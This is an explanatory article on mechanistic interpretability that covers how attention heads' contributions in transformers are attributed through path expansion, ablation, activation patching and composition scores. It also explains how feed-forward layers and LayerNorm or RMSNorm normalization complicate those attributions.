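# Attributing behaviour to attention heads in large transformers: the effect of feed-forward layers and normalization

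## How transformer layers read from and write to a shared vector

A large language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. Their main components are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information held at a single word. A small model has over a hundred heads, and a large one can have thousands. Attributing a behaviour to heads means determining how much each head contributed to a particular output.

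Attributing behaviour to attention heads is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs internally. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that in a small transformer containing only attention heads, the heads' contributions to the output can be calculated exactly by path expansion, which multiplies out the weights into separate routes from input to output. Models in practical use also have feed-forward layers, and normalization steps that rescale each component's input. In these models the contributions can only be approximated, and there are several ways to do so. All of them describe the parts of a transformer as passing information to each other through a shared vector.

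### One token's path through the model

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small is an early open model from OpenAI with 12 layers and 12 heads in each.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then keeps one vector at each position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A component *reads* the stream by taking it as input and *writes* to the stream by adding its output. The stream does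 no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. What a component writes stays in the stream for all later components, unless one of them erases it by writing its negative.

An attention head works on the stream in two halves. The first half settles where to take information from. At the final "to", the head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector q. At that position and every earlier one it multiplies the stream by another matrix, W_K, to get a key vector k. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

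A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)

Here i is the present position, j runs over the positions up to i, and d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights A are the head's attention pattern. The second half settles what to move. The head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from the stream x_j at each position, averages the values using the attention pattern, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

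head output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

In the example, some late heads of GPT-2 small put most of their attention weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the final position. Wang and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name for these heads.

Programmers usually stack the results of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals running each head separately with its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. We can ask what a single head contributes only because each head writes its own vector. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, let several heads share keys and values to save memory, but those heads still have separate queries and output weights, so each still writes its own vector.

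A feed-forward layer comes next. It reads the stream at one position and has no access to the others:

feed-forward output = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The function σ is nonlinear. The original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₁ usually maps the stream into a space about four times as wide, and each dimension of that space is a neuron. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual division of labour in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*: attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts. The layers are still nonlinear in newer designs, which put a gate on the neurons (SwiGLU) or choose among many smaller feed-forward layers for each token (mixture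 of experts).

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the vector that reaches the end is a plain sum:

x_final = embedding + Σ (outputs of all heads) + Σ (outputs of all feed-forward layers)

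For GPT-2 small, the sum at each position has 157 terms, apart from constant biases: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Each term is a vector that one can inspect separately. The equation is exact, but it doesn't show how each term depends on the terms before it.

### Normalization

Components do not read the residual stream as it stands. A normalization step first divides it by a measure of its own size. Two versions are in wide use. For a vector z with d entries, LayerNorm is

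LayerNorm(z) = γ (z − μ)/σ + β, with μ = (1/d) Σ z_i and σ = √((1/d) Σ (z_i − μ)²)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the entries, and γ and β are a learned scale and offset for each dimension. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset:

RMSNorm(z) = g z/RMS(z), with RMS(z) = √((1/d) Σ z_i²)

and g is again a learned scale for each dimension. Take z = (3, −1, 1, 1) and ignore the learned parameters. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation about 1.41, so LayerNorm gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). Its root mean square is about 1.73, so RMSNorm gives (1.73, −0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Doubling every entry of z would leave both results unchanged.

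Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They hypothesized that LayerNorm succeeds because it rescales its input, not because it subtracts the mean. The two methods are equivalent when the mean is zero. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

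It matters a great deal where the step sits. In the pre-normalization block, which *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes as the modern standard, the order is:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

logits = W_U Norm(x_final)

Each component normalizes what it reads from the stream but leaves the stream itself unchanged, so the sum above stays exact. But the model normalizes that sum once more before computing the logits, and the divisor depends on every term. The original 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, which rescaled the stream itself. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that this arrangement produces large gradients near the output at the start of training. It therefore needs a slow learning-rate warm-up, which the pre-normalization model can do without.

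Some current models don't fit this template. *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 normalizes a block's output before adding it to the stream, x + Norm(f(x)). One head's contribution to the stream then depends on the other heads in its layer, because the normalization divides by a value computed from the sum of all their outputs. Peri-LN, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes as a recently adopted placement, normalizes both the block's input and its output.

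Hyper-connections are a larger departure because they replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Each component reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes scaled copies of its output back to all of them (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *GHC*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using a constrained form of this design. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not extend naturally to several. Results from single-stream models may therefore not carry over to these newer models.

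### The question of attribution

Researchers more often measure a head's contribution to the difference between two logits than to a single logit. Here the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

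Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit has an arbitrary baseline, which the logit difference removes. The difference also leaves out heads that raise all names equally. It suits the additive stream because, apart from normalization, it is the amount of the stream that lies along one fixed direction, so each component adds to it or subtracts from it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Effects on probability don't add up this way. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already done. However, crude damage to the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer, which raises the difference even though nothing useful has happened.

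People attribute behaviours to heads because they hope to explain, monitor or edit those behaviours. Heads are few enough to test one at a time, and the attention pattern shows where each one takes its information from. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates what a successful attribution might offer. Switching off five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 on average, and its general score by only 1.0. Switching off five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) edits a model by scaling the weights of located components to make it safer. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

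### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests a head by replacing its output and seeing what changes. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with a vector of zeros, so a head that copies "Mary" writes nothing. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. If those prompts contain many different names, the average may still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name. *Resample ablation* uses the head's output on another prompt, so the head might write "Alice" instead.

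The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result. A head's output is an average part plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. Zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later components may rely on the average as a fixed offset. How much the choice matters depends on the size of the average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations on individual units, which are smaller than heads. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Mistral and three other models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, which much of the early work on heads used, the averages were often not close to zero and the correlation was 0.541.

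*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's output can do harm. It can delete information, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, or it can feed later components false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage on the task. A constant conveys nothing about the prompt, so any further damage from the usual ablations must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component (heads and feed-forward layers together), the least possible damage was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. On these figures, most of the damage from a standard ablation comes from spoofing. The size of an ablation effect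 is therefore weak evidence of how much a head contributed, though the ranking of heads may be more reliable.

*Activation patching* gives the experimenter more control by using two matched prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of a chosen component, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching only detects components that track a difference between the two prompts. Both of these prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching does not detect components that deal only with those shared features. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation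 would instead identify components that track the language.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) classifies patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's influence runs through intermediate steps. Influence can also run through intermediate steps inside a transformer. For example, a head might add 2 to the difference between "Mary" and "John", and a later feed-forward layer might read what the head wrote and subtract 0.5 in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines these effects by what one changes and what one holds fixed.

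The *total effect* of a head is the change in output when one alters the head and recomputes everything after it. Removing the head in the example lowers the difference by 1.5.

The *direct effect* is the change that results from altering the head while keeping every other component's output at its original value. Here the difference falls by 2. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix.

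The *indirect effect* is the change when we keep the head's output but replace the later components' outputs with those they would have produced without the head. The feed-forward layer no longer subtracts anything, so the difference rises by 0.5.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example because the logits are a sum, which requires the divisor in the final normalization to stay the same. In a real model, the divisor changes too. A head's direct effect also depends on the position it writes to. A head that writes only at the second "John" has no direct effect on the prediction of the word after "to", because another head must first carry its information to the last position.

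Published figures for "direct effects" are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it passes through no other head, even if it passes through feed-forward layers. By their definition, the direct effect of removing the head in the example is a fall of 1.5, whereas McGrath and colleagues would report a fall of 2.

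## Exact attribution when a model has only attention heads

Elhage and colleagues derived the path expansion for a transformer with no feed-forward layers and no normalization. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, the rest of the computation is addition and matrix multiplication, so the output is a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the logits.

The simplest model has no layers. If e_i is the embedding of the token at position i, the logits at that position are W_U e_i, which depend only on the current token. Such a model can learn little beyond which tokens often follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The term W_U e_i, called the direct path, also appears in the expansion of every larger model.

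### One layer

Between applying W_V and W_O a head only takes a weighted average, so we can merge the two matrices into one, W_OV = W_O W_V. Adding the heads' outputs to the embedding and applying the unembedding gives

logits at i = W_U e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h e_j

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one head h through one earlier token j, and equals an attention weight multiplied by a fixed vector. For example, if a head's attention weight of 1 on the token "Mary" would add 5 to the logit of "Mary", a weight of 0.6 adds 3.

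The fixed vectors come from the table W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix. The table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues call it the head's OV circuit, and it determines how the head affects the output if it attends to a given token. A second table, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. Leaving out the constant √d_head, the score between positions i and j is e_i^T W_QK e_j, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K.

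Together the two tables describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the present token "in" attends back to "keep" and the head raises the logit of "mind". Splitting the pattern between two tables causes errors. Because the OV circuit has no access to the present token, a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

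The sum is linear in the tokens only if we treat the attention weights as fixed. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests imagining two runs of the model, one to record the attention patterns and another with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input. Researchers later turned this idea into a practical method. If the patterns are free to change, linearity fails because softmax weights must sum to one. When a new word in the sentence attracts attention, "keep" receives less, and the head's contribution through "keep" shrinks even though no entry for "keep" has changed in either table. A head's share in an output therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model's weights.

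### Two layers

In a two-layer model, the second layer reads a stream that already contains the first layer's output. Substituting the one-layer expression into the second layer and multiplying out gives four groups of terms:

logits at i = W_U e_i

+ Σ_h1 Σ_j A^h1_ij W_U W_OV^h1 e_j

+ Σ_h2 Σ_j A^h2_ij W_U W_OV^h2 e_j

+ Σ_h2 Σ_h1 Σ_j (A^h2 A^h1)_ij W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 e_j

The first line is the direct path, and the next two are paths through a single head. In the last line, a first-layer head h1 moves information to an intermediate position, and a second-layer head h2 moves it on from there. The pair behaves like one extra head with attention pattern A^h2 A^h1 and output-value matrix W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, their virtual head attends two tokens back.

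With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, one for each route through the heads. Each term has an exact value, but the expansion does not determine how to divide a virtual head's term between its two members. Removing h1 with the attention patterns fixed removes its own term and the terms of all its virtual heads, and the same is true of h2. Adding up the effects of removing each head in turn would therefore count every virtual head twice.

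This matters little if the virtual heads contribute little. Elhage and colleagues checked by running their two-layer model repeatedly with recorded attention patterns. In one run, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the next, they added the saved outputs, which allowed paths through one head, and each further run allowed paths through one more head. The virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues expected that virtual heads might matter much more in larger models.

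### Query, key and value composition

Two attention heads compose when the later one reads the earlier one's output. A virtual attention head arises from *V-composition*, in which the later head's values contain the earlier head's output, changing what the later head moves. An earlier head can also change where the later head attends, but the logit expansion doesn't show this because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. To see this effect, we have to expand the attention scores as well.

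Let w_i be the sum of what the first-layer heads wrote at position i, so that a second-layer head reads e_i + w_i. Its score between positions i and j is then

e_i^T W_QK e_j + w_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK w_j + w_i^T W_QK w_j

The first of the score's four terms compares the two tokens themselves. The second is *Q-composition*, where earlier heads affect the query, the third is *K-composition*, where they affect the key, and in the fourth they affect both. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proved that the strengths of Q- and K-composition set an upper limit on the fourth term, so it is not an independent channel. The four terms sum exactly to the score, but their effects on the attention weight are not additive because the score passes through the softmax.

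All three kinds of composition depend on products of a later head's input matrix and an earlier head's output matrix, such as W_K^h2 W_O^h1. Elhage and colleagues call these products *virtual weights*. The model doesn't store them, but they describe how strongly the later head reads each output the earlier head can write, however many layers lie between them.

### The induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text reaches "Durs" again. The right next token is "ley".

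Two heads can together predict "ley" after "urs" when the pair has appeared earlier in the text. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before, so at the first "ley" it writes information about "urs" into the residual stream. At the second "urs", a second-layer head forms a query from the current token and compares it with the keys of earlier positions. The query matches the key at "ley", which contains the information the first head wrote there. The second head therefore attends to "ley", and its OV circuit raises that token's logit.

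This is K-composition. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the relevant part of the score is

e_i^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 e_(j−1)

which should be large when the tokens at positions i and j−1 are the same. Elhage and colleagues tested whether the matrices had this property. They used the eigenvalues, which are mostly positive when a matrix tends to map each token to itself. Both the matching matrix above and the copying matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads. These heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about language are of no help.

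The example also shows that the exact sum can miss a head's contribution. The previous-token head acts here only through A^h2, the attention pattern of the induction head, which the sum treats as fixed. So the sum attributes the whole rise in the logit of "ley" to the induction head and none of it to the previous-token head, although the induction head can't find "ley" without the previous-token head. To account for the previous-token head's contribution, we have to explain the attention pattern separately.

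Even in a two-layer model, the simple account of induction is incomplete. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test of this account on an attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The test replaces every input that the account treats as irrelevant with its value on another text. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change. Giving the induction heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction is useful. Keeping only the inputs named in the simple account recovered 35% of that difference.

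Even with complete access to the equations, the right explanation wasn't obvious. The weakest part was the claim that the query depends only on the current token's embedding. Restricting just the query this way recovered 51%, compared with 79% for the key and 90% for the value. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. The induction heads use the outputs of those heads, and they also use the last three tokens instead of one. An explanation that included these inputs recovered 86%, and a less specific one recovered 91%.

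### Composition scores

One would like to find composing heads without testing every pair on data. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which measures how strongly the later head's matrix M responds to the earlier head's output matrix:

‖M W_OV^h1‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

Here M is W_QK^h2 for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and W_OV^h2 for V-composition. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Wang showed that for randomly oriented matrices, the square of the score averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, the chance level is about 0.036.

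The only substantial composition in the original diagram of scores for the two-layer model was K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the library used to produce it. To save time, the code had moved the first matrix in a product to the end, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The code accidentally measured the extent to which an induction head builds its query from the same directions that the previous-token head writes to. That quantity is high for induction and filters out most other composition.

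The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall than the original did. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error had made the model look simpler than it was, but it affected only this diagram and not the path expansion.

The score has proved less reliable in trained language models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it in GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads known from earlier experiments to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The results improved when they split each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading one direction and writing one. For example, one component of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for composition with a later head that copies names. Removing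 the highest-scoring component from a single head usually weakened the later head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%. The approach worked for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition, the kind that induction heads use.

One problem with the composition score is that it gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares it with a measure that counts only how far the heads' subspaces overlap. In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap measure was high for the top induction head with each of two previous-token heads, but the composition score was high for only one of these pairs. The composition score also changed substantially under a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights.

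Trained heads are far from randomly oriented, so a score above chance is not informative by itself. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that 55% of head pairs were significantly above chance for K-composition and 34% were significantly below it. For V-composition, 65% were below. The V-composition result fits the weak virtual heads in the two-layer model, though the score doesn't measure how much a virtual head contributes on real text.

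Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. Grouping the heads by these connections placed all five known induction heads in one group of 30. Fixing the outputs of the whole group at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size and distribution over layers. Fixing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. Evidently, the weights can help identify which heads to investigate, even in a model with feed-forward layers, but they show only which connections are possible, not how much a head contributes on a given prompt.

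### What the exact account requires

For path expansion to give useful and exact contributions, four conditions have to hold:

- No feed-forward layer may lie between one head's write and the next component's read. A nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into a sum of functions, so the paths can no longer be multiplied out.
- The normalization scale must be constant. Elhage and colleagues absorbed the rest of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights, but the divisor changes with the input.
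- We must know the attention patterns. One run of the model supplies them, for one prompt at a time.
- There must be few enough paths to inspect. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 of them, or about 23 trillion, even without feed-forward layers.

Elhage and colleagues' own small models used LayerNorm, so the models didn't fully meet the second condition. They treated LayerNorm's divisor as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through it, and warned that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers, such as two virtual heads.

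They also acknowledged that the account covers little of a normal model. A third of the parameters lie outside the feed-forward layers, but they thought the fraction one could understand from attention alone was "even smaller than 1/3rd" because many heads interact with those layers. They did expect some circuits in large models to consist mainly of attention heads, and reported finding induction heads in those models too.

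"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not equate exactness with understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. The paper compares knowing a one-layer model this way to having the weights of a giant linear regression, where the whole algorithm is visible but far too large to hold in one's head. An entry may also be zero only because another head already does the same job.

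### Interference in virtual weights

When there are too many virtual weights to read, reading only the largest can mislead, because a large weight may do nothing useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes this to superposition, meaning that models represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than the stream has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. When we multiply out the weights, these overlaps appear as connections between unrelated features. In one of the paper's toy models, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

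Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a trained transformer. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one layer with four heads and a feed-forward layer, and no normalization. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using more interpretable features, and tracked the remaining error separately. Multiplying out the paths turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

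These virtual weights connect tokens and positions to features and logits, and features to logits. Some of the connections run through a head, and one group determines the attention scores. None connects one head to another, because heads in a one-layer model don't compose. The study is therefore indirect evidence about composition between heads, though models with such composition also have too many features in too few dimensions, which is what causes the interference.

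Turner and colleagues estimated each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. It belongs to the direct path, W_U W_E, which is the simplest term in the expansion.

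For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and led to sensible tokens. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights by size did far more damage. But measuring effectiveness requires running the model on a large amount of text, which loses the main advantage of reading the weights directly.

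Filtering also left many weights to explain. Of 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of this one-layer model's weights (about 8 million), and keeping 99% would require 13.6% (about 45 million).

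## What normalization does to a head's contribution

Even in a model with no feed-forward layers, normalization makes path expansion inexact, because every component reads the residual stream divided by a number that depends on the outputs of all earlier components. The other steps of LayerNorm are easier to handle.

### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the stream x. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones. The learned scale γ, often called the gain, amounts to a diagonal matrix D_γ, and the learned offset β is a constant vector. If the next component multiplies what it reads by W and adds a bias b, then

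W LayerNorm(x) + b = (W D_γ C) x/σ(x) + (Wβ + b)

Both brackets contain only constants, so we can compute them once and store them in place of W and b. Researchers call this folding, and it doesn't change the model's outputs. With RMSNorm, only the gain needs folding.

The division doesn't fold because the divisor is different for every input. It isn't a sum over components either. If c_k is the output of component k after subtracting its mean, then

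σ(x)² = (1/d) (Σ_k ‖c_k‖² + 2 Σ_{k<m} c_k · c_m)

GPT-2 small has 157 components, so at its final normalization the formula has 157 squared lengths and 12,246 products of pairs. A head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream raises the divisor more than a head with an equally large output at right angles to it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component therefore affects almost every later one. This is true even when the later component reads none of the directions the earlier one writes to.

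### Frozen scale and direct logit attribution

The usual remedy, called the frozen scale approximation, treats the divisor as a constant. Researchers run the model, record the divisor at each normalization, and use those values in every later calculation about that run.

Direct logit attribution applies it to the last normalization. Let S be the recorded divisor, h the head's output at the final position, and u the row of the unembedding matrix for the token of interest, with the gain and the centring folded in. The head's contribution to that token's logit is

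DLA(h) = u · h / S

Normalization divides every component's output by the same S, so the contributions in a given run add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant that comes from the offset β. However, u · h / S only approximates how far the logit would fall without the head, because removing the head would also change S. Baroni and colleagues therefore define the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalization.

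### Removing a head just before the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of the discrepancy. Take a head whose output no later component reads, so that only the final normalization lies between it and the logits. Let r be the final stream after centring, so that the logit is u · r / S, leaving out the constant. Now replace the head's output h with h′, which changes the divisor to S′:

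new logit = u · (r − h + h′)/S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Here ΔDE = u · (h′ − h)/S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head lowers the divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The smaller divisor raises the whole logit by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor matters this much because it acts on the whole logit, which is twenty times the head's contribution.

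Removing a head outright usually lowers the divisor. The squared length of the stream falls by ‖h‖² + 2 h · (r − h), which is positive unless the head's output, h, points substantially against the rest of the stream, r − h. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each block's attention heads and feed-forward layer read the stream in parallel in this model, so no later component reads what the last heads write. On the 2% of a million tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, zero ablation lowered the divisor in all cases, mean ablation in 98.75% and resample ablation in 90.66%.

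Another head in the same layer accounted for about 5% of the length of the stream. In the example above, a 5% drop in the divisor would give a new logit of 9.5/0.95 = 10, so removing the head would leave the logit unchanged. Removing a head with the same effect on the divisor but a smaller contribution would raise the logit. Rushing and Nanda observed this effect when zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's direct effect on it was positive. They count this rescaling as one cause of self-repair, accounting for perhaps 30% of it.

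Nor does the error disappear for heads that make up only a small part of the stream. For small h, removing the head changes the logit by approximately

−u · h/S + logit × (h · r)/(r · r)

Both terms shrink in proportion to h. Frozen scale keeps the contribution and drops the rescaling, even though the rescaling can be nearly as large. The distinction is easy to miss. For example, *Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), leaves normalization out of its equations for simplicity, on the grounds that a first-order approximation describes it well. But a first-order approximation would include both terms, and in the example above it gives a fall of 0.30, close to the true 0.31.

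The rescaling term also depends on the choice of output measure. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline that would affect the term, so Rushing and Nanda first shift the logits to average zero. When the measure is the difference between two logits, that difference replaces the logit in the formula. In the Mary-and-John sentences, where the average difference is 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 gives a rescaling term of only about 0.07. Freezing the scale should therefore work better for a modest logit difference than for a single large logit.

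### Models without normalization

Removing normalization from the model avoids the approximation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. The rest of LayerNorm is linear and can be folded into the weights.

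Removing all the normalizations at once broke the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the model for a few steps after each removal to let it adapt. They started with the normalizations before the feed-forward layers, then removed those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and lastly the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, the removals ran from step 20 to step 104 of 300, with about half a million tokens per step. A training penalty kept the size of the residual stream similar across positions, and without it the method didn't work on the larger models. As a control, they trained copies with LayerNorm in place for the same number of steps.

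The table gives the loss on The Pile, a large text dataset, excluding texts that contain tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Some of the increase comes from the fine-tuning itself, and in GPT-2 large nearly all of it does. Training for longer did not close the gap to the control. The models without LayerNorm are also more fragile. On the unfiltered collection, three texts out of 10,000 raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm to 130, while the median loss hardly changed. These texts contained characters such as tabs in combinations that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million.

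Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every head of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In the fine-tuned control, it was 58%. Without LayerNorm, it was necessarily zero because both calculations reduce to the same dot product.

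An error of half the effect is large for a method that many studies use as their first step. But the figure pools all heads, so it doesn't give the error for a typical head, and it may not apply to logit differences. The exact contributions also come from a different model. Baroni and colleagues consider the two models internally similar but advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other.

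The researchers expected attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, to improve as well, but it didn't. On 480 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, the average improvement over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The error probably comes mainly from the remaining nonlinear parts, attention and the feed-forward layers.

GPT-2's last feed-forward layer contains "confidence neurons", whose large outputs affect all logits about equally. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale therefore attributes no logit difference to them. But their outputs lengthen the residual stream and raise LayerNorm's divisor, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues revealed this effect by removing LayerNorm. When they fixed the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 medium at their average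 values, the loss rose in the original model but stayed the same in the model without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. A head could in principle act in the same way, and direct logit attribution would miss it.

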